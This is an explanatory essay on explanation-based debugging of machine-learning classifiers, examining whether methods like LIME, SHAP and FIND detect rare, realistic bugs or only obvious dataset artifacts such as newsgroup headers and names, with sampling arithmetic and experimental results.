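# Does explanation-based debugging find rare, realistic model bugs, or only obvious dataset artifacts?

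## How explanation-based debugging works, and why its tests were called too easy

In explanation-based debugging, people look at explanations of a machine-learning model's predictions and point out what looks wrong, and a developer or an automatic routine uses their corrections to improve the model. The models are mostly classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort new inputs such as emails or X-rays into categories. A classifier can score well on the usual tests and still have learned the wrong thing, because the test examples normally come from the same collection as the training examples and share its quirks. An explanation may reveal such a quirk.

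*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) traces the idea to a 2010 proposal for a two-way exchange, in which the system explains a prediction to the user and the user explains the correction back. In the paper's email example, someone who wants messages about a project in a particular folder can see which words the program relies on and add or remove a few, which is quicker than spending weeks collecting enough new messages to retrain it. *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning* (Teso, Alkan and colleagues, 2023) surveys a wider field in which people use explanations to teach new models from scratch as well as to repair old ones.

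"Bug" has a broader meaning here than in ordinary programming. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) defines a model bug as contamination, anywhere in learning or prediction, that makes the model predict wrongly or learn an association that causes errors. The contamination can be in the training data (wrong labels, or birds that always appear against a blue sky), in the model itself (a coding error that resets some of its weights), or in the inputs it later receives (kinds of pictures it never trained on). Most of the argument over explanation-based debugging concerns the training data, especially spurious correlations. In a spurious correlation, an input feature goes with a label in the data but is not a reason for the label. Such a feature, like the blue sky, is called an artifact.

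"Debugging" is ambiguous too. Some researchers use it to mean finding the cause of an error, and others include fixing it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) treats the two as different decision problems. In its framework, a developer who debugs a model has to produce a better one, measured by accuracy on new data, while a researcher who audits a model has to identify what caused an unwanted behavior. A developer can happen to find a retraining recipe that helps without learning what was wrong, and an auditor can identify the cause exactly without being able to remove it.

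### Explain, collect feedback, update

Suppose a library trains a classifier to sort readers' messages into complaints and requests. Most of the complaints in its training data came through a web form that stamps "Ref" and a number at the top, while most of the requests came by email. The classifier does well on held-out messages, which follow the same pattern. Then a reader uses the web form to ask for a new atlas, and the classifier labels the message a complaint.

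The first step is explanation. A librarian opens the message and sees a score beside each word. "Ref" has a large score in favor of "complaint", and "atlas" has a small score against it. The second step is feedback, in which the librarian marks "Ref" as irrelevant. The last step is the update. A developer deletes the "Ref" stamp from every training message and retrains the classifier, which must then rely on other evidence.

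Each step has many variants. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, a survey by Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021) of this work on models that process language, lists explanations made of word scores, rules or influential training examples. Feedback can range from ticking off a word to writing out how one would have reasoned about the case. Developers can then update the model in three ways. They can change its parameters directly, which is fast but needs a model simple enough for people to read. They can change the training data, as the library did, which works with any model. Or they can alter the training process, such as by adding a penalty whenever the model gives weight to something that people have rejected. The loop can run once or many times, but repeated corrections that each improve a single prediction can make the model worse overall.

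The library example also shows how hard it is to tell whether the explanation and the feedback helped. The librarian might have noticed the stamp by reading a few messages, without seeing any scores, and the developer might have repaired the classifier by collecting more labelled emails. An experiment has to compare people who saw explanations with people who did not to show that the explanation helped. To test the feedback, it also has to compare the update with some way of improving the model that takes less work.

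### One prediction or the whole model

The word scores in the example are attributions, numbers that represent how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. For a picture, the parts are pixels or patches, and the scores usually appear as a heat map. LIME, a widely used method for producing attributions, dates from 2016. It makes many altered copies of the input, for example with some words missing, and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that are more like the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the attributions.

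An attribution of this sort is a local explanation, which accounts for one prediction but not for what the model does on other inputs. A global explanation describes the model's overall behavior, such as a list of the words that count most for each category or a small decision tree that imitates a large network. Some models are transparent enough that their own parameters serve as a global explanation. For a complex model, a global explanation has to leave out a great deal to be understandable. Local explanations keep the detail, but somebody has to read them one at a time.

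### Where the criticism came from

The complaint that these tests are too easy goes back to one slide in *Explaining Machine Learning Predictions*, a tutorial that Lakkaraju, Adebayo and Singh gave at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2020. The presenters first described the usual ways of testing whether explanations help with debugging. Experimenters show people a faulty classifier with explanations and ask whether they would trust it, or show them two classifiers and ask which is better. Other experimenters let people remove features that look wrong and measure the change in accuracy, or check whether explanations help find mislabelled training examples. A few slides later, the presenters wrote that the evaluation setup "is often very easy/simple (or unrealistic)", giving as examples that the "bugs" are obvious artifacts and that the classifiers being compared differ from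 each other.

Both worked in the field they were criticizing. Singh was one of the three inventors of LIME, and Adebayo had just led the study that the definition of a bug above comes from. Their slide is broader and vaguer than its later use suggests. It is about evaluating explanations in general and doesn't mention data cleaning or rare bugs.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni developed an earlier remark into three criticisms in their survey, first posted in April 2021. First, the bugs in existing studies are artifacts that simple text preprocessing could remove, such as by stripping punctuation or blanking out names, so success against them is weak evidence of success against real-world bugs. Second, less frequent bugs may not show up in global explanations, which are too coarse, and may take many local explanations to spot. Third, feedback brings only minor improvements when the model is already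 reasonably good.

These criticisms are not equally well supported. The preprocessing criticism is based on a review of what researchers had tested. The rare-bug criticism is mostly an argument, and Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni hedge it with "may" throughout. The closest their survey comes to evidence is that FIND, Lertvittayakumjorn's own system, which uses only global explanations, worked better on significant bugs than on less obvious ones. For the criticism about good models, they cite one user study, by Smith-Renner and colleagues in 2020.

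Their review found only 15 studies through a citation trail and 16 keyword searches. Thirteen included text classification, and all 15 used English data. Five used 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts in which details such as an author's punctuation habits can give away the topic. Thirteen used local explanations, and ten of those used no other kind. Ten used simple, older classifiers, and only two used pretrained language models, which already dominated natural language processing by then. In four studies, the experimenters simulated the feedback instead of collecting it from people.

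Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni left out work that reveals bugs without fixing them, so their criticism applies to the full debugging loop and less to explanations as a means of discovery. Their table also shows that ten of the 15 studies used natural artifacts, which were in the data before any experimenter touched it. "Unrealistic" must therefore mean something other than "made up" for the charge to apply to those ten.

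Calling the tests too easy may partly refer to how experimenters choose the examples that participants see, which Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) criticize in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*. In the usual setup, either every example contains the bug or the experimenter shows only the examples that do. This requires knowing in advance which examples contain the bug, which nobody does in practice, and it hides how much work it takes to find them. The objection would apply even if every bug in the literature were subtle and natural.

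More recent work has not settled the matter. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) applies the same loop to image classifiers that first detect human-understandable concepts, such as "beach" or "grass", and then predict a label from them. An expert removes the concepts that should not matter, and the system reweights and augments the training data before retraining. Accuracy on the worst-performing subgroup rose by up to 26%. However, the tests used benchmarks with known spurious correlations, the kind of test critics had complained about.

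A benchmark that tries to address this criticism exists only as a plan. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes deliberately breaking software agents, for instance by making a temperature sensor read five degrees too high, and having an AI coding agent repair them using various explanation methods. The score is how well the repaired agent performs. To avoid crediting explanations with repairs that ordinary debugging would have managed, a control condition gives the coding agent no explanation method. The coding agent never has to name the cause of a bug, so the benchmark would measure how much explanations help with repairs without testing whether they help find the cause.

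### Four properties of a bug

"Obvious" and "realistic" each cover several properties that can vary separately. Four matter for judging the criticisms of the tests: how often the bug appears, whether a person can see it in the input, whether anyone suspected it beforehand, and whether cleaning the data removes it.

Frequency is the easiest to define. Idahl and colleagues call an artificial artifact a decoy, and measure its coverage as the share of all inputs that contain it. They also measure its productivity, which is the largest share of those inputs that have the same label. The two are independent, which makes rare bugs possible. In one of their datasets of film reviews, they removed every negative sentence containing the word "movie". All the remaining sentences with the word were positive, so its productivity was 100%, but its coverage was below 3.3%. The model still learned to associate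 "movie" with the positive label. On original test sentences containing the word, its accuracy fell to 47.5%, about the level of chance. If the model would otherwise have got 90% of those sentences right, this would lower overall accuracy by less than 1.5 percentage points.

Whether a person can see the bug in the input is a separate matter. An earlier decoy for the same reviews put the word "text" into every positive sentence and "video" into every negative one, at a random position. The resulting sentences are ungrammatical, and anyone who reads a few will notice. A sentence with "movie" in it looks like any other sentence from a film review, but attributions reveal the bug by marking the word as strong evidence for a positive verdict. Explanations are most useful for bugs like this, which are invisible in the raw data but plain in the explanation. Other bugs are hard to see in either.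 In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) blurred the backgrounds of images so that blur correlated with one label. A heat map can direct attention to the background, but it can't show whether the model is using the blur or what the background contains. A bug like this doesn't have to be rare to be hard to notice, and it can affect every image in a category.

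Whether anyone suspects a bug beforehand depends on the investigator as much as on the bug. The same paper describes a hypothetical engineer who receives a model for detecting knee arthritis from X-rays. The model is supposedly ready for use in a hospital, but it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image. The tag is plainly visible, but to confirm the problem with attributions, the engineer has to compute them for images that contain the tag and for the label that goes with it. A method that tests for named concepts needs someone to name "hospital tag" first. An experimenter who tells participants what to look for has therefore done part of the debugging for them. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish repairing a failure that someone has already specified from detecting a faulty mechanism when nobody has said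 what would count as one. They observe that people often discover the second kind of problem "manually by chance or intuition".

The strength of the preprocessing objection depends on what the person cleaning the data already knows. Routine cleaning uses steps that a careful developer would apply to any dataset, such as stripping headers, punctuation and names. If those steps remove the bug, explanations were unnecessary, and a fair experiment should report the result of routine cleaning as its baseline. Targeted cleaning deletes a particular feature because someone has found that it causes trouble. A routine script would probably remove the library's "Ref" stamp, but it would not delete the word "movie" from film reviews, and a developer who deleted that word on purpose would already have found the bug. Even then, deleting one feature may not be enough, since others can carry the same information.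 Enouen and Galhotra added their retraining step partly because the concepts that remain after an expert's deletions can still encode the deleted ones.

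## Why rare bugs slip past both overall and single-case explanations

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni made their argument about rare bugs in one sentence, without numbers. Simple arithmetic can quantify the argument and show which parts of it a developer can get around.

### Averages hide rare words

One common way to build a global explanation is to compute attributions for every text in a collection and average them word by word. A word scores zero in any text that doesn't contain it, so its overall average is its average score where it occurs multiplied by the share of texts that contain it. Suppose a classifier relies heavily on a word it ought to ignore, with an attribution of 0.6 wherever the word occurs. If the word occurs in only 0.5% of texts, its overall average is 0.003. A harmless word with an attribution of 0.05 that occurs in 20% of texts averages 0.01, so it ranks higher, and hundreds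 of other harmless words may too. A developer who reads only the top 20 entries would then miss the bug. The problem word would have to occur in about 1.7% of texts to match the average of that one harmless word.

Other global explanations miss rare bugs for a different reason. A small decision tree trained to imitate the model has only a few dozen branches. A branch for a word that appears in 0.5% of texts can improve the tree's agreement with the model by at most half a percentage point, so training will usually use the branch for a more common pattern.

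The same effect appears in real data. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, modeled the risk of death for 14,407 people from 79 features, mostly health measurements. They computed SHAP values, which use a rule from game theory to divide a prediction among the features. A bar chart of the average values made some medical tests look unimportant. A second plot, with one dot per person for each feature, showed that those same tests greatly raised the predicted risk for a few people with abnormal results. These were plausible risk factors rather than bugs, but a rare bug with a large effect would stand out in the same way. Averaging causes the dilution, so a global display that shows individual values can avoid it. But the dot plot is readable because there are few features. A text classifier may use 50,000 words, and somebody has to decide which of them to plot.

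### The obvious repair, and what it brings up with the bug

A developer could instead average each word's score only over the texts that contain it. The bug then scores 0.6 and the harmless word 0.05, so the bug correctly ranks higher. But this change also raises the ranking of many rare words whose scores are noise. In many text collections, around half of the distinct words occur only once, so the average for each of those words is a single score. Methods that work on any model, such as LIME, estimate scores from random samples, so the scores vary from run to run. Lundberg and colleagues avoid this variation with an exact calculation, but it works only for models built from decision trees.

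Suppose the collection has 10,000 texts, and 20,000 words occur once each and have no real influence. If the random error in a score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, about 27 of those words will score above 0.6 by chance. The bug, which occurs in 50 texts and scores 0.6, will rank about 28th, so the developer who reads the top 20 entries will miss it again.

A minimum count helps. If the developer drops every word that occurs in fewer than 20 texts, the random error in the remaining averages falls to 0.045 or less, and scores of 0.6 almost never arise by chance. The bug stays in the list and is easier to spot. But the cutoff removes any bug that affects less than 0.2% of texts, and a person still has to separate the bug from words that score high for other reasons. For example, "abysmal" scores high because it expresses a film reviewer's verdict, and a model may have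 learned a large weight for a harmless name because the few training texts that mentioned it happened to share a label. The list also covers only single words, so it misses bugs that depend on a combination of words or on a word's position in the text.

The criticism holds for plain averages but not for every global explanation. With a count threshold and enough data, a fairly rare one-word bug can reach the top of a list.

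### How many single cases a person has to read

A local explanation shows the bug's full score of 0.6, but only to a person who opens a text containing the bug, and such texts are hard to find.

Let p be the bug's prevalence, the share of inputs it affects. A randomly chosen case misses the bug with probability 1 − p, and n independent cases all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. To have a 95% chance of meeting the bug at least once, a person needs this probability to be no more than 0.05, which gives

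n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For a 95% chance of seeing a bug at least once, a person must read roughly 3/p random cases, where p is the bug's prevalence and is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A bug with a prevalence of 1% requires reading 299 cases, and one with a prevalence of 0.1% requires 2,995. At 30 seconds per explanation, that is about 2.5 hours and 25 hours of reading. In the film reviews that Idahl and colleagues altered, the word "movie" has a prevalence just below 3.3%, so a person would need to read at least 90 cases, which would take 45 minutes. Ten random cases would include a 1% bug less than one time in ten.

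The same calculation appears in other work on testing for rare failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives the figure of 299 for red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs from an AI model. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which covers laser-based object detection for vehicles, uses the formula to set a minimum number of independent test units and calls that minimum necessary but not sufficient. Independence matters for text too, because thirty emails from one thread may amount to little more than one independent example.

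The formula also helps to interpret a search that found nothing. According to *SignalCount* (2026), which concerns approximate counts of database records, a sample of 1,000 would miss something with a prevalence of 1% only about once in 23,000 tries. Small samples can easily miss rare events. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) reports an experiment in which tools failed at random at set rates. At a rate of 0.1%, none of the 30 groups of 50 trials had a failure. The formula predicts about 28.5 groups with no failures, so the result reflects the number of trials and doesn't show how models behave when a tool fails.

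Seeing the bug once may not be enough, since a person can easily dismiss a single odd explanation as a fluke. If a bug affects 1% of cases, a person needs to review about 630 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least three times, roughly twice as many as for seeing it at least once.

The formula gives the number of random cases needed to find one particular bug, but finding any one of many bugs takes fewer. If a model has 100 bugs, each affecting a different 0.1% of inputs, then 10% of inputs contain a bug, and 29 random cases give about a 95% chance of finding one. A developer will then find bugs quickly but have trouble knowing when to stop testing. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by building on the Good-Turing estimator, a method from 1953. Applied to testing, the method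 estimates the chance that the next case will reveal a new bug by dividing the number of bugs seen exactly once by the number of cases tested. If 500 cases reveal ten bugs once each, the estimate is 2%. The paper derives an upper bound on this chance that stays valid however often the developer checks it, so the developer can stop testing once the bound is low enough.

Their basic guarantee requires independent draws from the inputs the system will meet in use and a correct judgment of whether each output is a failure. They extend it to other sampling schemes and to cheap, imperfect judges supplemented with some correct labels. But if the judge checks only whether the answer is right, it won't count a right answer reached for a bad reason as a failure.

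### Seeing the bug and recognizing it

A person can look at an affected case and not notice the bug. If someone who sees such a case recognizes the bug with probability d, each random case leads to a discovery with probability pd instead of p, and the number of cases they need to review rises to roughly 3/(pd).

| Prevalence | Cases if d = 1 | Reading time | Cases if d = 0.3 | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
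| 3.3% | 90 | 45 minutes | 302 | 2.5 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 2.5 hours | 998 | 8.3 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 25 hours | 9,985 | 83 hours |

These figures assume that the person has an independent chance of noticing the bug each time it appears, which may be wrong. Perhaps 30% of people know that a tag in the corner of an X-ray identifies the hospital. The others could read 10,000 explanations without recognizing the problem. Showing the bug to more people would help, because if nine people saw it, the chance that at least one would recognize it is about 96%.

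A high d is worth little if people also raise alarms about cases with nothing wrong. If a person reads 998 cases, recognizes a 1% bug 30% of the time, and wrongly objects to 5% of the clean cases, they raise about three correct alarms and 49 false ones. Kaur similarly argues that if a red-teaming procedure provokes harmful output from safe and unsafe models equally often, its failure to do so provides no evidence of safety, however high its success rate. In Kaur's illustrative figures, when a procedure that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones finds no harm in one run, that provides as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts from an ordinary benchmark for a rare harm. By the same reasoning, an explanation that sharply separates buggy cases from clean ones can help more than reading additional cases.

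### Theorems about what attributions can reveal

How large d can be depends on whether an attribution reliably indicates that the model uses a feature. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some popular methods can't guarantee this in general. Their theorem covers methods whose scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over some baseline inputs. The methods must also give each feature the score it would have had alone when the model simply adds up separate effects. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a baseline input, meet both conditions. The theorem doesn't cover LIME or plain gradients.

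For the attribution methods the proof covers, no rule based on the attribution alone can do better than guessing, in the worst case, at deciding whether a model is sensitive to a feature. A rule that catches at least 80% of the models that use the feature must give false alarms at least 80% of the time for some model that ignores the feature. The proof shows how to construct a model that combines any local behavior with any attribution value. This is possible because the attribution also depends on the model's output on baseline inputs far from the case being explained.

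The theorem applies only when the feature varies continuously around the case, the baseline includes values outside the small range under study, and the possible models include simple piecewise-linear functions, which ordinary neural networks can represent. A word that is either present or absent doesn't meet the first condition, and Idahl and colleagues did reveal the "movie" bug with Integrated Gradients. The theorem is also a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often trained models behave badly. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten neural networks for each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image tests treated each pixel as a separate feature, while people read heat maps by region,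 so the results may understate what a person could learn from a heat map.

Bilodeau and colleagues also propose testing a suspected feature directly by changing it many times and rerunning the model. This only works if someone already suspects the feature. If the model's output can't change too abruptly, the chance of detecting a real dependence after n tries has the same form as the sampling formula, 1 − (1 − x)^n, where x depends on the size of the effect and how abruptly the output can change. Here, though, a computer does the repetitions. In their example, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect reliance on a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

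An explanation of one case can reveal little about other cases unless enough is already known about the model. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if it narrows the set of models that could have made a given prediction to a less complex set, where complexity measures how well the models in a set can fit random labels. If all a person knows is that the model is some differentiable function with bounded outputs, a gradient at one point is not informative, because one can always bend a function very close to that point to produce the required gradient without changing its values at the sampled points. SHAP values are also uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Both kinds of explanation become informative under stronger assumptions, such as small gradients and curvature for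 gradient explanations and shallow trees for SHAP values.

This supports a premise of the sampling argument, that a person who finds no problem in one case can't conclude that similar cases are free of problems. But training is likely to produce only a small fraction of all differentiable functions, and someone debugging a model doesn't need a guarantee. An odd score for "movie" in one review may prove nothing about other reviews, but it can prompt someone to delete the word from a hundred of them and check whether the model's predictions change.

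The same 1/p pattern appears when checking whether the explanations themselves are accurate. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers an auditor who sees only a random sample of inputs with the model's predictions and explanations. Each explanation is supposed to hold in some region around its input, and the auditor needs several sampled points inside a region to test it, so the data required grows roughly in inverse proportion to the share of inputs in the smallest region. In one of the paper's constructions with 20 input dimensions, any reasonably accurate linear explanation at certain points covers less than a billionth of the inputs. The bound does not apply to developers who can generate new inputs inside the region and run the model on them.

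### Choosing cases instead of drawing them at random

The 3/p figure applies only when a person reads randomly sampled cases. Algorithms can group or rank cases so that fewer need reading, and AI agents can read far more of them than a person can. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes two other methods for language models: extrapolating from small tests to the scale of real use, and optimizing inputs to produce a particular behavior. Both require knowing which behavior to look for.

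The simplest method is to explain only the predictions the model got wrong, as two of the studies reviewed by Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni did. If a model is 95% accurate and a bug affects 1% of inputs, always causing an error, the bug accounts for a fifth of all errors. A random sample of 14 errors then has a 95% chance of including it. At 30 seconds per explanation, checking them takes seven minutes, compared with two and a half hours when sampling from all predictions. In general, looking only at errors multiplies the bug's share of the sample by the error rate on affected inputs divided by the overall error rate.

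A related approach attributes the size of a model's error, rather than its prediction, to the input features. Lundberg and colleagues did this for a model that predicts how long hospital procedures will take. When they deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data, the swap was not visible in the overall error, but a plot for one of the rooms clearly showed when it began. Similar plots revealed a previously unknown fault, a temporary misconfiguration of the electronic records that affected some procedures.

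Both approaches depend on the bug causing errors in the data at hand. Many spurious correlations don't, because they also hold in the test data, so the model is right for the wrong reason. If a developer tests the "movie" model on reviews altered in the same way as its training data, the word always predicts the correct label. None of the model's errors will involve the bug, so explaining them won't reveal it. On the original reviews, the model does no better than chance on sentences with the word. If it got 90% of the other sentences right, the bug would account for about 15% of errors, and a sample of 19 explained errors would probably include one caused by the bug.

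Real artifacts often predict the label imperfectly, so a model that relies on one makes a few errors. If a feature goes with its label 95% of the time and the model always follows it, the model is wrong on 5% of the cases with that feature. Looking only at errors is then no better than random sampling for finding the bug if the model's overall error rate is also 5%, and worse if the overall rate is higher.

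This weakens the case for error-driven search as a test of explanations. Idahl and colleagues point out that ordinary performance measures are enough to detect a bug that makes predictions wrong, as resetting some of a model's weights does. Explanations have the most to add when the predictions are right, but a developer who looks only at errors will not find the bug in those cases. Test data from another source can make some of these bugs cause errors, if the accidental pattern doesn't hold there. Otherwise the developer has to search the correct predictions, which are nearly all of a good model's predictions.

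## Human feedback on text classifiers with strong artifacts

A person who reads explanations will see a common artifact almost immediately, and some of the best-known experiments with human feedback used data full of common artifacts. One such dataset is 20 Newsgroups, a collection of about 18,000 posts to 20 online discussion groups. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) gives an example from the atheism and Christianity groups. The word "Posting", which comes from the message header, occurs in 21.6% of the training posts but only twice in the Christian ones. A random sample of ten posts has a 91% chance of containing the word. The test posts have the same pattern, so a classifier that treats "Posting" as a sign of atheism scores well on them.

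### What headers and names give away

scikit-learn's *The 20 newsgroups text dataset*, a documentation page from a widely used machine-learning library, lists more of these clues. Headers such as "NNTP-Posting-Host" are more frequent in some groups than in others. A header or signature may show that the sender belongs to a university. The word "article" reflects how often the members of a group quote each other, because a quotation usually begins with "In article" and a message number. Some people also posted so often that their names identify the group. In the page's example classifier, "keith" and "livesey" are among the ten strongest words for atheism, alongside "god" and "atheists".

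The library has an option that strips headers, signatures and quotations. The page reports how this affects a naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that adds up the evidence from each word separately, when it sorts posts from four of the groups. The scores are macro F1, which accounts for both false alarms and misses, weights every category equally and has a maximum of 1. The classifier scored 0.882 with everything left in, 0.773 when only the test posts were stripped, and 0.770 when the training posts were stripped too. About an eighth of the original score therefore depended on the stripped material.

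Stripping the metadata is now routine. The page recommends it because the lower score is more realistic, and newer scikit-learn example code warns that the metadata can make the problem "too easy". Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, hosts a copy of the dataset with the metadata already removed.

These scores show how much the classifier gained from the clues, but not whether stripping them out makes a classifier better at recognizing the same topics elsewhere. Part of the drop may also come from losing good evidence, since quoted passages are often about the group's topic. A preprocessing baseline for a debugging study would have to train a classifier on stripped posts and test it on texts from another source.

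### Deleting the words that LIME highlights

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) built a test of that kind in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME. They collected 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity, then trained a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, on posts from the two newsgroups. It labelled 94.0% of the newsgroup test posts correctly but only 57.3% of the web pages, where random guessing would have scored 50%.

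They then hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay, to improve the classifier. The workers had no training in machine learning and didn't know the web pages existed. Each worker saw ten posts, with ten words from LIME's explanation of each, and marked the words the classifier should stop using. Ten workers took part in the first round, and the researchers retrained a separate classifier for each worker without the marked words. Five new workers corrected each of those classifiers, which produced 50 more, and a third round produced 250. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so each final classifier took just under 11 minutes of human work. Average accuracy on the web pages improved with every round.

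Workers' corrections also produced better classifiers when an algorithm chose the posts they saw than when the posts were random. The algorithm picks posts whose explanations together cover as many important words as possible. Workers who saw these posts deleted 200 words on average over the three rounds, compared with 157 for those who saw random posts. The algorithm defines a word's importance as the square root of its total attribution across all posts, which reduces the disadvantage of rare words without removing it. In a collection of 1,000 texts, a word with an attribution of 0.6 in five texts has an importance of 1.7, while a harmless word with an attribution of 0.05 in 200 texts has an importance of 3.2. Ten posts chosen this way would probably not include the rarer word.

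The workers' answers suggest that the artifacts were easy to recognize. The workers saw at most 300 different words, in three rounds of ten posts with ten words each, and deleted 200, or at least two-thirds of them. At least half of the workers chose 174 of the deleted words, and all of them chose 68. They may have deleted everything that had nothing to do with religion, which requires no insight into how the classifier works.

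Nobody in the experiment deleted words without LIME's help, for instance from a list of the most frequent words in each group. The closest thing to a cleaning baseline comes from another experiment in the same paper, in which workers had to pick the better of two classifiers. The researchers had trained one of them on posts from which they had manually removed many of the features that don't generalize. It got 88.6% of the newsgroup posts and 69.0% of the web pages right. Cleaning by hand improved accuracy on the web pages by almost 12 percentage points without crowd feedback. Ribeiro and colleagues don't compare the crowd's classifiers with this one when they discuss the word-deletion experiment, so it's unclear how much the crowd added to what the researchers could do themselves.

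### Switching off learned features

Deleting words works for a classifier that treats words as separate inputs, but a neural network combines them into learned features. In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) asked people to judge those features. Their classifiers were small convolutional networks, which scan a text for short phrases. Each network had 30 features, ten each for phrases of two, three and four words. For every feature, the researchers made a word cloud of the training phrases that activated it, with larger type for stronger activation.

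Ten Mechanical Turk workers looked at each cloud and chose the category that it fitted, or said that it could be either. If the majority's choice didn't match the category that the network used the feature for, the researchers disabled the feature. In mathematical terms, the last layer of the network calculates the probabilities of the categories as

p = softmax(Wf + b),

where f is the list of feature values, W contains the weight of each feature for each category, b is a constant for each category, and softmax converts the totals into probabilities. FIND multiplies each entry of W by the matching entry in a table Q, which initially contains only ones. Changing a feature's column in Q to zeros disconnects the feature from every category. The researchers then retrained the last layer on the original data, while the part of the network that detects phrases stayed fixed.

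A preliminary experiment tested whether people can judge features this way. The researchers trained networks on only 500 restaurant reviews, so that some features would be poor, and ranked the features by the workers' ratings. Disabling the ten best-rated features lowered macro F1 from 0.732 to 0.676, while disabling the ten worst-rated raised it to 0.743. On product reviews in four categories, disabling even the worst-rated features lowered the score slightly, from 0.829 to 0.821. The ratings were less informative for recurrent networks, which process a text word by word. On the restaurant reviews, disabling these networks' ten middle-rated features hurt performance more than disabling the ten best-rated. The researchers suspected that the word clouds for these networks didn't accurately show what the features did.

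### FIND's results on newsgroups and product reviews

The 20 Newsgroups experiment used the same two groups and the web pages that Ribeiro and colleagues had collected. Based on the workers' answers, the researchers disabled an average of 14.33 of the 30 features across three networks. Macro F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on newsgroup posts but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on the web pages, which would be expected if the disabled features had learned quirks of the newsgroups. Many of the prominent words for atheism were people's names, such as Keith, Gregg and Schneider. The F1 score for atheism on the web pages rose by about 15 percentage points.

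According to an appendix, the researchers stripped the headers and footers before training. This matters for the preprocessing criticism because the gain came on top of part of the standard cleaning, which had left the names behind. But they don't mention stripping quotations, and the line that introduces a quotation usually names the person quoted. The experiment didn't test that step, which might have removed many of the names. It also didn't test blanking out all personal names, one of the simple steps that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni later suggested, which would have removed nearly all of them.

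FIND therefore has a partial preprocessing baseline, while the word-deletion experiment's only baseline is the hand-cleaned classifier. Neither tests the full recommended stripping on the outside pages. Such comparisons are rare in the field. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni observe that most studies compare a model only with itself before debugging, or compare versions of one debugging method.

FIND's experiment on Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewelry is a better test of less obvious bugs. The task was to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and the data had no obvious artifacts. The workers' answers still led the researchers to disable six features. One responded to phrases like "my 3 year old", which often appear in positive reviews because parents mention that a child loves a product. Macro F1 fell from 0.862 to 0.856 on clothing reviews and rose from 0.695 to 0.701 on music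 reviews. Accuracy on a mixture of products rose from 0.792 to 0.797. The researchers think the gains were small because most of the features were already relevant, so the networks usually predicted correctly without debugging.

### When feedback made the bias worse

Two other FIND experiments tried to reduce gender bias. In one, the networks had to decide from a short biography whether someone was a surgeon or a nurse. Most of the surgeons in the data were men and most of the nurses were women, so the networks often misclassified female surgeons and male nurses. The researchers measured the bias by comparing error rates:

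FPED = |FPR − FPR(men)| + |FPR − FPR(women)|.

FPR is the false-positive rate on all texts, and the other two terms are the rates on texts that mention men or women. FNED is the same sum for false negatives. Both are zero when the error rates are equal.

After the researchers disabled about 11 features on the workers' advice, FPED fell from 0.250 to 0.163 and FNED from 0.338 to 0.149, while macro F1 dropped only from 0.950 to 0.934. Some biased features remained because they combined gender with occupation, as in "she supervises nursing students", and most workers considered such phrases relevant. The researchers then had one annotator disable every feature whose main phrases contained a gendered word, which lowered FPED to 0.118 and FNED to 0.085 with almost no further loss of macro F1.

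The other experiment used networks trained on labelled tweets to detect abusive language, which tended to classify harmless texts about women as abusive. The crowd's feedback made this bias worse, raising FPED from 0.232 to 0.303 and FNED from 0.212 to 0.220. The bias also increased on a second dataset of comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Many features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, such as "these girls are terrible". The workers reasonably judged these to be signs of abuse, so the features stayed. The single annotator, again following the stricter rule, disabled 18 of the 30 features. On the original dataset, this reduced FPED to 0.205 and FNED to 0.184, but macro F1 fell from 0.783 to 0.743. On the Wikipedia comments, FNED also fell, while FPED changed little.

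Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni nevertheless use gender bias in abusive language detection as their example of a significant bug on which FIND worked well, in contrast to the product reviews. The biographies would have been a better example. The abusive language result suggests a different difficulty. The bias was strong and people saw the gendered phrases in the word clouds, but they could only keep or discard a whole feature, and the useful evidence was mixed with the harmful.

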